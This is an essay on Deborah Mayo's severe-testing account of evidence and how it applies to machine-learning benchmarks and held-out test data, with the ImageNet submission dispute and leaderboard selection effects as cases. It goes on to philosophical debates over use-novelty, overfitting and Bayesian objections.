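# Severe Testing and Held-Out Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models

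## What a severe test is and how machine-learning models are tested

Severe testing is an account of scientific evidence that the philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed since the early 1990s. Its central rule is that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed had it been false. Machine-learning researchers have their own rule for honest testing, which is to score a model on examples that played no part in building it. Following this rule often makes a test more severe, since a model that has merely memorised its training examples will usually do badly on new ones. But developers usually test a model, change it and test it again before they arrive at the score they publish.

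A 2015 dispute shows the difficulty. ImageNet was then the leading contest in image recognition, and a team at the Chinese company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%, which the trade site Netimperative described as a narrow lead over Google and Microsoft. The rules let each team submit results to the contest's test server twice a week. ImageNet (2015) announced to participants that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, with more than 40 submissions in one five-day stretch. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period. The organizers saw two ways a team could benefit from extra submissions. It could pick the best of many nearly identical models by test score, which they said gave a small but potentially significant advantage. It could also use the test results to choose which methods to work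 on next. The team apologized for what it called a mistake.

Suppose a developer builds 200 versions of a model, keeps the one with the best test score and reports that score. The score partly reflects how good the model is and partly reflects luck on those particular test items, and picking the top score selects for both.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, isolated the effect of chance by entering one model twice, under different names, on Chatbot Arena, a public site that rates language models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were around 20 points each, so the gap is unsurprising, but a developer free to publish only the better copy would have passed four competitors without improving the model. The same researchers counted 27 private versions that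 Meta tested on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models, and the site did not require Meta to make all of them public. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), noise in human voting alone can raise the best of 27 scores by about 45 rating points, enough to change the order of neighbouring models. That figure comes from a sample with a median of only 163 matches per model, and the gain shrinks as votes accumulate.

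### Mayo's severity requirement

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, states the requirement in two parts. The data must agree with the claim, and there must be a high probability that the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false. The first part is easy to meet. An error rate of 4.58% agrees with the claim that a model recognises images well, whatever the developer did to get it. To apply the second part, one has to work out what the same procedure would have produced if the claim were false.

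In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) give the example of a student who earns a very high score on a challenging exam. The score is good evidence that the student has mastered most of the material if a student who had not would almost never score that high. If the student instead sat the same kind of exam 200 times and handed in only the best result, the same score would be weaker evidence of mastery, because someone with a shaky grasp of the material would be much more likely to get it.

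So severity depends on more than the claim. Mayo and Spanos write it as a function of three things, SEV(test, outcome, claim), and treat it as a property of the whole test procedure, including the inference someone wants to draw. In the exam example, the procedure changed while the mark and the claim stayed the same. Changing only the claim can affect severity just as much. In a toy example of Mayo's, 100 measurements of the temperature of a body of water average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in that average) of one degree. The claim that the true mean exceeds 151 degrees passes with severity 0.84, and the claim that it exceeds 153 degrees passes with severity 0.16.

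The severity of 0.84 is the probability of a reading below 152 if the true mean were only 151. It does not mean that the claim has an 84% chance of being true, and computing it does not require a prior probability for a mean of 151. Mayo (2024), in *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics*, distinguishes how well a test has probed a claim, which severity measures, from how probable the claim is. In 2015, for example, it was quite believable that a new network from a well-funded team would recognise images well, but that claim could still have been poorly tested.

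Mayo calls practices that spoil a test in this way "biasing selection effects". These are choices of data or hypotheses that violate the severity requirement, seriously alter how far a claim meets it, or make that impossible to assess. Leaderboards often have the last problem. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) point out that outsiders don't know how many private versions lie behind an entry or how similar those versions were. Each extra version is another chance at a lucky score, but a near-copy adds less of a chance than an unrelated version. In their scenarios, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

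### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually guard against a misleadingly high score by holding back some data. They divide the available examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The model learns from the training set. Developers then use the validation set to tune the model, which means comparing versions, such as networks of different sizes or with different settings, and making adjustments based on the results. They use the test set only to calculate the final score. Course slides from the University of British Columbia state the "golden rule" of machine learning, which is that the test data cannot influence the training phase in any way.

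A benchmark turns the same arrangement into a public competition. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) list its four components: a learning problem, which fixes what the model has to predict; a standard data set, split into training and evaluation parts; a metric; and a public leaderboard. They trace the format to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, needed a way to tell whether the artificial-intelligence projects it paid for were making progress. For ImageNet, the learning problem was to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, with roughly 100 test images per class. A prediction counted as correct if the photograph's assigned label was among the model's five guesses.

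The golden rule of statistical theory was to lock the test set in a vault, as Hardt recalls in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, but machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet for anyone to use as often as they liked. ImageNet's contest was stricter because the organizers kept the test answers on their own server, but every score the server returned still gave the submitting team a little information about those answers.

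### Observed and expected scores

Nobody cares much about the particular 100,000 or so photographs in ImageNet's test set. They matter as a sample of the photographs a model might meet. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its correct answer and s for the scoring rule, which could be 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. On a test set of n examples the observed score is a plain average:

observed score = (1/n) · Σ s(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with the sum running over i = 1, …, n

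An observed error rate of 4.58% on 100,000 images means about 4,580 misses. The expected score is the average over the whole population from which the examples came:

expected score = E( s(f(X), Y) )

Here X and Y stand for a randomly drawn input and its answer, and E for the average over all such draws. Nobody can compute this number directly, because nobody has the whole population. It has to come from the observed score by inference, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (who write both quantities as errors) give three conditions that together justify the step:

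1. The test data are independent of the models. Training on the test examples violates this, and tuning against the scores can violate it too.
2. The test examples are independent draws from one and the same distribution.
3. The test set is large enough for the observed score to lie reasonably close to the expected one.

The sample-size condition is the easiest to quantify. For a single model fixed in advance, an observed error rate of 4.58% has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points on 100,000 images and about 0.7 points on 1,000. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that no one can directly test the condition that draws are independent, and in practice it serves as a guideline for collecting the data.

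They also stress that the three conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. The independence condition in particular has weaker versions. Some dependence between models and test data, including the kind that arises when developers adapt to earlier results, need not invalidate the inference from observed to expected score, but it widens the margin of error or requires a larger test set to keep the same margin. Under a weaker version, one has to ask how much contact with the test data there was, of what kind, and how precise a conclusion the developer wants to draw, whereas the golden rule treats any contact as a violation.

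### The structural and the epistemic condition

The two demands are a structural condition and an epistemic condition. The structural condition is that the test data did not influence how the model was built, tuned or selected. The epistemic condition is that the whole procedure, including tuning, would probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. An auditor with full logs could check the structural condition without knowing what anyone meant to conclude from the score, but the epistemic condition is meaningless until someone states a claim.

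These labels are only descriptive and are not Mayo's. Mayo contrasts severity with use-novelty, the requirement that the data were not used to construct the hypothesis they are said to support. In *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, Mayo (1996) argues that the two often go together but that a test can have either without the other.

Machine learning has simple examples of both kinds. Suppose a developer tests a model once, on 20 fresh examples, and it gets 19 right. This test fully meets the structural condition. But a model with a true accuracy of only 90% would get at least 19 right about two times in five, so the test hardly probes the claim that this model's accuracy exceeds 90%.

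Suppose again that the developer of the 200 submissions did nothing worse than pick the best of 200 finished models. The structural condition fails. But if all 200 had a true error rate of 10% or more, almost certainly none would score as low as 4.58% on 100,000 images by chance, because the gap is more than fifty standard errors. The claim that the chosen model errs on fewer than one in ten images of this kind therefore passes a severe test despite the selection. The claim that it beats a close rival may not, because the small advantage that worried the organizers could account for the whole difference. The organizers also worried that test results would steer the research. That effect is harder to bound, because later models then depend on earlier scores and the arithmetic for 200 separate tries no longer applies.

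### What a score is used to claim

People use benchmark scores to support at least three kinds of claim, and the same score can be good evidence for one and poor evidence for another.

The most literal claim is about a level of performance, namely that this model's expected error rate is about 4.6% on images like these. The three conditions above are tailored to this claim. Selection biases it directly by making the reported error rate lower than the expected one.

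To rank models is to claim only that one is better than another. Such a claim is in one respect safer than a claim about scores, because if selection raises every model's score by the same amount, the order stays the same even though every score is wrong. Part of the complaint against the Baidu team was that it had taken chances the other teams had not, so its results were no longer directly comparable with theirs. But ranking claims are also more fragile, because the gaps between neighbouring models are often tiny. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one model outranks the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of language models, and found that 391 lacked statistical support even before allowing for hidden selection. Hardt reports that rankings from the ImageNet era replicate surprisingly well on other data sets, while accuracy figures do not. The two findings concern different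 models and benchmarks, but they are compatible, because the broad order of a field can be stable while the order of neighbouring models is mostly noise.

The most ambitious claims are about a broad ability, for example that computers have become better at recognising images in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that such claims require a sound estimate of the expected score, evidence that performance carries over to other benchmarks, and reasons to think that the benchmark's problem, data and metric capture the task. They consider the case for ImageNet's absolute error rates weak and the case for its rankings of models considerably stronger. They cite an estimate that about a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label. The contest also accepted any list of five guesses that contained the assigned label, so a model that answered "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel,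 fan" to a picture of a miniature schnauzer would have got full marks, even if its developers had never seen a test result.

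## Philosophical arguments on whether independent data are needed for a severe test

The golden rule of machine learning resembles the older rule against double-counting in the philosophy of science. Under this older rule, data used to arrive at a hypothesis cannot also count as evidence for it.

Two episodes after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York show why people find this rule attractive and why it can't be quite right. Within 24 hours, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility. Their claims carried little weight because they called after the first news reports, when anyone could have fitted a confession to the news. Less than a week later, investigators named the man who had rented the van that carried the bomb. They had also worked backwards from known facts, including an identification number on a mangled piece of the van's chassis, but their case was strong. Mayo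 opens *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* with this contrast, and in her account of double-counting she tries to explain what separates the investigators from the callers.

### The case for use-novelty

In the nineteenth century William Whewell thought that a theory deserved special credit for predicting facts not yet observed. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress mainly the uninformed. In 1974 the philosopher Alan Musgrave traced such disagreements to two views of evidence. On the logical view, support depends only on the hypothesis, the evidence and the logical relations between them, so it can't matter which came first. On the historical view, support also depends on the setting in which someone proposed the hypothesis. Musgrave belonged to the school of Karl Popper, who wanted theories to run a real risk of refutation. Popper complained that Freud's psychology could explain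 a man who saves a drowning child and a man who fails to equally well. A theory that its author keeps adjusting to fit the facts seems to run no more risk of refutation than Freud's.

The school then had to say which facts count as new, or "novel", and Mayo (2018) distinguishes three answers. Temporal novelty requires that nobody had the data when the hypothesis was proposed. This excludes too much, since astronomers had long known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit that became strong evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity. Theoretical novelty requires that no existing hypothesis already predicted the data. John Worrall, another philosopher of the school, objected that this arbitrarily favours whichever hypothesis came first. Use-novelty requires only that nobody used the data to construct or select the hypothesis. Worrall became its main defender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia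 of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Musgrave instead counted a prediction as novel if the best rival theory did not also make it.

Worrall argues that a theory can fit the facts remarkably well because someone engineered it to fit, in which case the success reflects its author's ingenuity. People overlook this explanation when they reason that the fit would be too much of a coincidence if the theory were wrong, because they assume that only truth or chance could explain it. Ronald Giere similarly wrote that facts used to build a hypothesis had no chance of refuting it "even if it were wildly mistaken".

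*Model-Selection Theory* (Steele and Werndl 2016) describes, and then criticises, a more careful position that Worrall developed later. Many theories have free parameters, which are quantities the general theory leaves open. For instance, the wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, but a physicist can work it out from the pattern of light and dark fringes the lamp produces. In Worrall's view, assuming that light is a wave, the fringes support the version of the theory with that wavelength over versions with other wavelengths, but they do not support the assumption itself. Reused data can therefore help to choose between versions of a theory without supporting the general theory.

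### Mayo's distinction between passing and passing falsely

Mayo has argued since 1991 that none of the three kinds of novelty is necessary or sufficient for a good test. In her view, people who asked for novelty were really trying to ensure that tests were severe.

Mayo's analysis centres on what she calls a construction rule, a procedure in which someone uses data x to build or select a hypothesis H(x) that fits x, and then cites x as evidence for it. The hypothesis is written H(x) because different data would have led to a different one. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, restates the severity requirement for such cases as the requirement that the rule be very unlikely to produce such a good fit if the hypothesis were false. A rule is stringent if it has a small probability of producing a hypothesis that is not at least approximately true.

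This exposes a gap in Giere's argument. If someone builds a hypothesis to fit the data, a good fit is assured "no matter what". That can mean no matter what the data turn out to be, which is correct, or no matter whether the hypothesis is true, which does not follow. Mayo separates two probabilities accordingly:

- (a) the probability that the procedure passes some hypothesis or other;
- (b) the probability that it passes some hypothesis or other even though that hypothesis is false.

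For a procedure that always builds a hypothesis to fit the data, (a) is 1 by definition. Only (b), which can be as low as zero, bears on severity. Mayo imagines a test that rings a bell when a hypothesis passes and sounds a buzzer when it fails. With a procedure that always builds a hypothesis to fit, the bell always rings, but that is harmless if it never rings for a false hypothesis.

Her simplest example is the average score of the students in her logic class on the SAT, the American college admissions test. She calculates it from all their scores and gets 1121. Whatever the scores had been, she would have reported an average that fitted them. Yet nobody would ask her to test the claim on new data, because the scores could not have led her to a wrong average, barring arithmetic errors.

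Worrall's third explanation has a similar gap. Mayo imagines a defence lawyer at the bombing trial who argues that the evidence fits the accused only because the investigators built their case to fit it. The investigators did do this, as investigators always do, but the jury needs to know whether their method would have led them to accuse an innocent man.

### Severe tests that reuse data

Mayo changed her mind because of a dent in her 1976 Camaro. Someone had backed into the car, and she went looking for a vehicle whose tail fin matched the dent. In her 2014 account, she found one near the scene, and police officers had the driver, whom she calls Smith, return and back up to her car again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. The dent had led her to Smith and was also evidence against Smith. Musgrave, then visiting her university, agreed that this broke the rule and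 admitted that defenders of use-novelty had perhaps overlooked such cases.

One could object that the case against Smith rests partly on new evidence, namely the paint chips and the second reversing manoeuvre. The shorter version in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* avoids this objection. There Mayo infers only the likely make of car, from the shape of the dent alone, reasoning that hardly anything but that type of fin could have produced it.

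Measurement works the same way. In an example from two of Mayo's critics, Marsha stretches a tape measure along her desk, reads 150 centimetres and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres. Had the tape shown 200, she would have concluded something else, so the reading both supplies the hypothesis and supports it. But Marsha is good with a tape measure and is very unlikely to be off by more than a centimetre.

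The standard statistical example is a confidence interval. Suppose a pollster finds that 45% of a random sample approve of the president, with a margin of error of three percentage points, and infers that between 42% and 48% of the population approve. The interval is centred on the sample result, so the sample can't contradict it. However, if the sampling assumptions hold, a 95% method misses the true figure only 5% of the time, and on Mayo's account the inferred interval passes with severity of about 0.95. This severity describes the method, not the particular interval. Mayo contrasts this with a "wishful thinking" pollster who concludes that at least half the population approve, whatever the sample shows. Both pollsters are certain to report something, but only the wishful one would report majority approval when there was none.

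Scientists also use this kind of inference for larger claims. Steele and Werndl describe a 2007 climate study of why the air near the Earth's surface became more humid between 1973 and 2003. The researchers compared a model that included both human and natural influences with one that included only natural influences. They estimated the size of each influence, a free parameter, from the humidity records. Both estimates differed clearly from zero, so they concluded from the same records that natural influences alone could not explain the trend. Under Worrall's rule, they should not have used the records that set the parameters to favour one general model over the other. Steele and Werndl find that, except in special cases, this prohibition fails under each of the main accounts of confirmation they examine, including the Bayesian one. They add that statistical methods for choosing between models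 give a special role to data not used for fitting, but still allow researchers to use data twice.

The hardest cases arise when someone uses data to explain away a bad result. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars during a solar eclipse to measure how far the sun bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 seconds of arc at the sun's edge, twice the Newtonian value. Two sets of photographs favoured Einstein. A third, from Sobral in Brazil, gave a result near the Newtonian value, and the astronomers discarded it because, they said, the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. Mayo defends their decision, although it looks like special pleading and their evidence for the distortion came partly from the suspect photographs. Her reasons are that the star images were blurred, the instrument was back in focus when the astronomers took comparison photographs in July, and they could not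 put a usable margin of error on the result without knowing precisely how much the focus had changed. Those grounds would have disqualified the photographs whichever theory they favoured.

Mayo contrasts this with Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that ancient peoples had lived through great cataclysms. When a culture that kept records had no record of one, Velikovsky attributed the gap to collective amnesia. This rule saves the theory whether or not anyone had amnesia. The eclipse example is more open to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Hudson, who argued from historical evidence that there were legitimate reasons to doubt the mirror explanation. But the distinction doesn't depend on how that dispute ends, and it also applies to a developer who removes mislabeled test items. Rechecking every label resembles the astronomers' procedure at its best, while rechecking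 only the items the model got wrong leaves in the errors that helped the model.

### Procedures that lower severity

Some kinds of data reuse do destroy a test. *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* (Mayo, 2008) gives the example of a researcher who wants to show that some quantity is not zero. The researcher computes a 95% confidence interval and, if it includes zero, keeps collecting data and recomputing the interval until it excludes zero. With normally distributed data, this procedure is certain to stop eventually, even if the true value is exactly zero. The final interval looks like any other 95% interval, but the 5% error rate no longer applies. This is because the stopping point depends on the data, and it holds even if the researcher chose the hypothesis "not zero" before seeing any data.

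In her other main example, a researcher looks for differences between adolescents who were breast-fed as infants and those who were not, comparing the groups on 20 factors such as juvenile diabetes, high blood pressure and psychological problems. For each factor, the researcher calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference in the population. The smallest of the 20 p-values is about 0.05, for psychological problems. The researcher reports that breast-fed children have fewer psychological problems and leaves out the other 19 results.

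Had psychological problems been the only factor under study, a p-value of 0.05 would have meant a 5% chance of so large a difference by luck alone. But the researcher would have reported any factor that came out this way. If none of the 20 differences is real and the comparisons are independent, the probability that all 20 p-values stay above 0.05 is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The probability that at least one reaches 0.05 is therefore

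1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The researcher's error rate appears to be 0.05 but is actually about 0.64. Mayo calls these the computed and actual error probabilities. The reported claim passes with a severity of 1 − 0.64, or about 0.36. There may be other reasons to believe the claim, but this study has hardly tested it.

By the same arithmetic, a claim found by hunting can still pass a severe test. If the smallest of the 20 p-values had been 0.001, the chance of seeing one that small by luck would have been about 0.02, and the claim would have passed with severity of about 0.98, even though the researcher would have searched just as widely and broken the rule against double-counting just as clearly.

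Use-novelty does not guarantee a severe test either. An astrologer who writes a vague forecast cannot have used the events of the coming year, but almost any year would fit the forecast. Mayo's historical example is the physicist Oliver Lodge, who said before the eclipse results came in that he would, if necessary, rescue Newton's theory by giving special properties to the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. His critics found that he needed a different constant for each phenomenon he wanted to explain. The example is imperfect because Lodge carried out the rescue after the results were known. Mayo also argues that researchers who state a hypothesis first have as much room for bias when they interpret and selectively report results as researchers who start from the data.

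### Hitchcock and Sober on overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, instead attribute the suspicion of reused data to the risk of overfitting. Real data contain noise, so even a true theory will not fit them perfectly. If a theory fits better than a true one would, it has probably fitted the noise and will predict new data badly. They suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a bad method only when nothing in the method guards against overfitting.

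The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their main example. Two scientists, Penny and Annie, end up with the same data. Penny bases a theory on the first part and then predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees everything before proposing a theory. Whether Penny's theory deserves more trust depends on what else is known. If both propose the same theory, it makes no difference who predicted what. If the theories differ but an outsider can inspect them, the outsider can score each one with a formula due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how accurately a model will predict:

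score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term is higher when the model fits the data more closely, and subtracting k corrects for the closer fit that models achieve through flexibility alone. Once the outsider has both scores, they learn nothing more from Penny's successful prediction. But if the outsider doesn't know what the theories are or how the two scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and the outsider has no such evidence about Annie.

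So far this is close to Mayo's position, since on both accounts the history of a hypothesis matters only because it may have introduced errors. But Hitchcock and Sober also argued that severity could not serve the purpose Mayo intended. According to Mayo, they considered two readings of the requirement that a good fit be improbable if the hypothesis is false.

On the first reading, which they call non-rigid, one asks how probable it was that the procedure would produce a good fit with whatever hypothesis it ended up proposing. A good fit was practically certain whatever the length of Marsha's desk, so her careful measurement fails the test, which makes the criterion too strict. On the second reading, which they call rigid, one fixes the hypothesis that the desk is about 150 centimetres long and asks how probable a fit with that hypothesis would have been if it were false. Marsha now passes,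 but so does the researcher who searched through 20 factors. The criterion does not account for selection, because the calculation treats the claim about psychological problems as if it had been the only one considered.

Mayo replies that this is a false dilemma. The non-rigid reading confuses the two probabilities Mayo had separated. It treats Marsha's certainty of reporting some length as a flaw, when the only concern is that she might report a wrong one. If the desk had been 200 centimetres long, she would have reported about 200, as a good measurement should. The rigid reading leaves out the construction rule. For Mayo, the relevant probability is that the whole procedure, including the construction rule, would produce a false hypothesis. This probability is very low for Marsha and about 0.64 for the hunter.

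This reply succeeds against the dilemma as stated, because a third reading gives the intended verdict in both cases. Statisticians already use that reading for confidence intervals.

It works less well as a general recipe. Mayo says that one can also apply her criterion to the particular hypothesis in hand, by asking how probable it is that the procedure would have produced *this* hypothesis if it were false. That version wrongly lets the hunter's claim pass easily. If none of the 20 differences is real, the procedure reports some false difference with probability 0.64, but it reports the one about psychological problems with probability of only about 0.03, because the mistake is equally likely to fall on any of the 20 factors. To get 0.36, one has to count every false claim the procedure could have produced and assume that none of the other 19 differences is real, which goes beyond assuming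 that the reported claim is false. There are good reasons to count this way if the aim is to catch hunting, but they do not follow from the phrase "if the hypothesis were false". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Mayo uses two versions of severity which reflect a single conception, while Mayo insists that the criterion stays fixed and only its application changes. On either description, someone has to decide which other outcomes belong to the procedure.

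That decision can be difficult. The 20 factors were in one study, but the researcher may have run other studies and left them unpublished. Mayo acknowledges in a note that describing the relevant procedure may itself take work. She also writes that she once expected statistics to have neat ways of computing the effect of data-dependent choices in general, as it does for some cases, but found that it often has none. These difficulties in applying the criterion do not justify the rule against double-counting, which is still wrong because it would rule out Marsha's measurement.

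### Tuned models as constructed hypotheses

In machine learning, the claim someone makes about the chosen model corresponds to the constructed hypothesis, and the tuning procedure corresponds to the construction rule. That procedure includes how many versions the developer tried, how each result influenced the next attempt, when the developer stopped, and which result the developer published. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it beats a rival on the test set, and then stops, is doing much the same as the researcher who samples until zero is excluded. A developer who tries 20 benchmarks and reports the one on which the model wins is doing the equivalent of hunting through 20 factors.

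Worrall's idea of conditional support also applies to machine learning. If a developer tries several settings of one method and picks the one with the best test score, that score gives some reason to prefer this setting to the others, but much less reason to think the method as a whole is good.

Strict use-novelty, on the other hand, would forbid a standard practice in machine learning. Suppose a developer finishes a model, tests it once on 100,000 new images and reports an error rate of 4.58%, give or take 0.13 percentage points. The developer has used the test data to construct the claim that those data support. The result is a confidence interval, as harmless as the pollster's. The structural condition is more lenient because it lets the test data determine what the developer says about the model, as long as they had no influence on the model itself.

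Since the structural and the epistemic condition can each hold without the other, there are four combinations.

| Structural condition | Epistemic condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | A team finishes a speech recogniser, then collects a large and varied set of new recordings and scores it once. It claims that the recogniser gets fewer than one word in ten wrong on speech of this kind, and the observed rate is far lower. |
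| Met | Not met | A team scores an image classifier on untouched photographs and claims that it can recognise cows. In every photograph of a cow there is grass, and in the others there is none. A model that had only learned to detect grass would have scored just as well. |
| Not met | Met | A team sets the cut-off of a spam filter, a single number, by looking at its errors on a million test messages. It claims that the filter is right far more often than guessing, on the evidence of the same messages. Moving one cut-off could not have made a useless filter look good on so many. |
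| Not met | Not met | The training data of a language model include the test questions and their answers, and the developer claims that the model can solve new problems of the same kind. A model that had only memorised the answers would have scored just as well. |

Changing the claim can change the second column but never the first. If the team claimed only that its cow classifier sorts photographs from this collection correctly, a large enough test would be severe, because the claim would be true even if the classifier relied on grass. Likewise, the language model's score is excellent evidence that it can reproduce those answers.

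### Reasons to keep the structural condition

Even if only severity matters in the end, one reason to keep test data untouched is that this is easier to check, since an auditor needs only full logs. Judging severity after tuning also requires estimating what the developer would have done if the results had been different. That is feasible if the developer followed a fixed rule, such as picking the highest score, but much harder if the developer tried an idea that came from looking at the errors, because nobody can observe what the same developer would have tried on many other test sets.

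Untouched data make this estimate unnecessary. However many versions the developer tried, and why, the model was fixed before the test examples could influence it. The calculation for a single model fixed in advance therefore applies, provided that the examples are a fair sample. This removes one known source of error, the selection of models that did well on the test items by luck, but it does not address the problem of the grass in the photographs.

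The burden of proof is another reason to keep test data separate. Mayo says that when nobody can work out how much selection has lowered a test's severity, the tester has to show that the hypothesis has been well tested. Keeping the test data separate answers one objection in advance. Otherwise the developer has to answer it by argument, and may find that there is no good way to calculate the effect of selection.

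Hitchcock and Sober's account gives outsiders another reason to want independent data. A buyer or a rival laboratory often can't inspect how a company built its model, so they are like someone who knows how well Penny and Annie did but not how either of them worked. For these outsiders, success on data that the developer could not have used is a sign that the method was sound. Philosophers call this view weak predictivism, and *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) is a recent contribution to the debate. Insiders may need this sign too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by Peter Lipton, who held that scientists judge their own adjustments poorly and may think a forced fix perfectly natural. The same is probably true of a developer who has spent months on a model.

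Researchers in other sciences have drawn a similar practical conclusion, and many now preregister their studies by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans before they collect data. Choi argues in *Preregistration and Predictivism* that philosophers who think prediction is better evidence than accommodation all have reason to support preregistration, although their reasons differ.

Dellsén has pointed out that prediction also has a weakness, because only data collected after a hypothesis is proposed could have been shaped to agree with it. A company that collects its own new test set after finishing its model meets the structural condition, but it also chooses the test items and already knows what it wants them to show. An old public test set avoids this problem, but the company has had years to tune its model against it.

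## Objections from Bayesian and performance-based accounts of evidence

On Mayo's account, two models can get the same score on the same test items but have very different evidence behind them if only one developer tuned against those items. Many statisticians disagree. Bayesians, who use probability to express how strongly someone should believe a hypothesis, often hold that once the data are collected, the plans and searches behind them no longer matter. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects for a different reason: he thinks tests are rules for making decisions, and doubts that they reveal which scientific claims are true.

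### The likelihood principle

The Bayesian objection starts from Bayes' theorem. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₀ and data x, it gives

Pr(H₁ | x) / Pr(H₀ | x) = [Pr(H₁) / Pr(H₀)] × [Pr(x | H₁) / Pr(x | H₀)]

The left side is the odds on H₁ after seeing the data. They equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data were under each hypothesis. Data can change the odds only through the Bayes factor. This leads to the likelihood principle, according to which all the evidence in the data, within a given statistical model, lies in how probable each hypothesis made them. The statistician Leonard Savage stated in 1962 that two results carry the same evidence about an unknown quantity if the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every value of that quantity.

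Suppose a developer asks a model 12 yes-or-no questions and it gets 9 right. A second developer keeps asking until the model makes its third mistake, which happens on the twelfth question. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the probabilities of these two results are

220 · θ⁹(1 − θ)³ and 55 · θ⁹(1 − θ)³

The constants 220 and 55 cancel in any Bayes factor, so the two results are equally good evidence about θ. In a significance test, however, only the second result is significant at the usual 5% level, because a model that only guesses would do at least this well 7.3% of the time under the first plan and 3.3% of the time under the second. The difference comes entirely from answers that nobody observed. Many Bayesians find this absurd, since the model got 9 of 12 questions right in both cases.

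It also makes no difference whether someone proposed H before seeing x or built it to fit x, because Pr(x | H) depends only on H and x. Mayo quotes the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, who accepted this consequence in 1977. She also quotes the statistician George Barnard, who pointed out that almost any hypothesis has a rival that fits better, namely that things had to turn out exactly as they did. For example, the hypothesis that a model is bound to get precisely these 9 questions right and these 3 wrong has a likelihood of 1, higher than that of any hypothesis about its general accuracy. A Bayesian can reply that such a hypothesis deserves a very low prior probability, but then the prior rules it out rather than the data.

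### Severity as a matter of design

Some Bayesians nevertheless want to keep the idea of a severe test. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) argue that severity belongs in the choice of hypotheses and the planning of the experiment. In their view, a test is severe if the competing hypotheses make specific and clearly different predictions. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a theory that correctly predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh of next month is more impressive than one that correctly predicts three rainy days that month.

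They also illustrate this with an invented trial in which a quarter of patients recover on one treatment and three quarters on another. Under a vague hypothesis, the first success rate is below 50% and the second is above 50%. Under a specific one, the rates are 20–30% and 70–80%. With 20 patients per treatment, the Bayes factor relative to a model that allows any success rates is 3.9 for the vague hypothesis and 16.5 for the specific one. Even with four patients per treatment, it is 4.4 for the specific hypothesis. On a commonly used scale, 3 to 10 counts as moderate evidence and 10 to 30 as strong.

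A Bayesian can also calculate beforehand how often an experiment would produce misleading evidence. With 36 people in each of two groups and a real effect of moderate size, van Dongen and colleagues put the chance of misleading evidence for "no effect" at 9.6%, and the chance of an inconclusive result at 55%. With 190 people per group, these fall to 0.2% and 1%. But they concede that once the data are collected, a Bayesian evaluates the evidence the same way regardless of how severe the test was.

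In her 2025 reply, Mayo focuses on this concession. Van Dongen and colleagues say that someone has evidence for a claim only if the Bayes factor is high enough and the chance of misleading evidence was low. If the likelihood principle holds, the second condition cannot affect the strength of the evidence once the experiment is done. Mayo is right that they can't hold both that condition and the likelihood principle. Their proposal makes sense as advice on planning experiments, but then it no longer gives a condition for having evidence.

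Mayo's other objection is that the two hypotheses in a Bayes factor need not cover all the possibilities. Van Dongen and colleagues suggest that a single white swan is a stringent test of "90% of swans are white" if the alternative is "all swans are black". She replies that the Bayes factor is infinite, but the swan does almost nothing to rule out 30%, or any other percentage above zero. Similarly, a high score is much more probable if a language model can solve the problems than if it guesses at random, but it may be just as probable if the model has memorised the answers.

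Van Dongen and colleagues criticize Mayo's temperature example, in which a reading of 152 degrees gives the claim that the true mean exceeds 153 a severity of only 0.16. They object that the severity would be the same if the normal temperature were 100 degrees instead of 150. Yet if 153 degrees means an ecological emergency, they argue, a reading of 152 where 100 is normal clearly calls for action. Mayo answers that inferring a mean above 153 from such readings would be wrong 84% of the time, and that comparing 153 only with 100 ignores the values in between. Her answer seems right about the evidence. It might still be sensible to act at 152 degrees, but the reason would be the harm that waiting could do.

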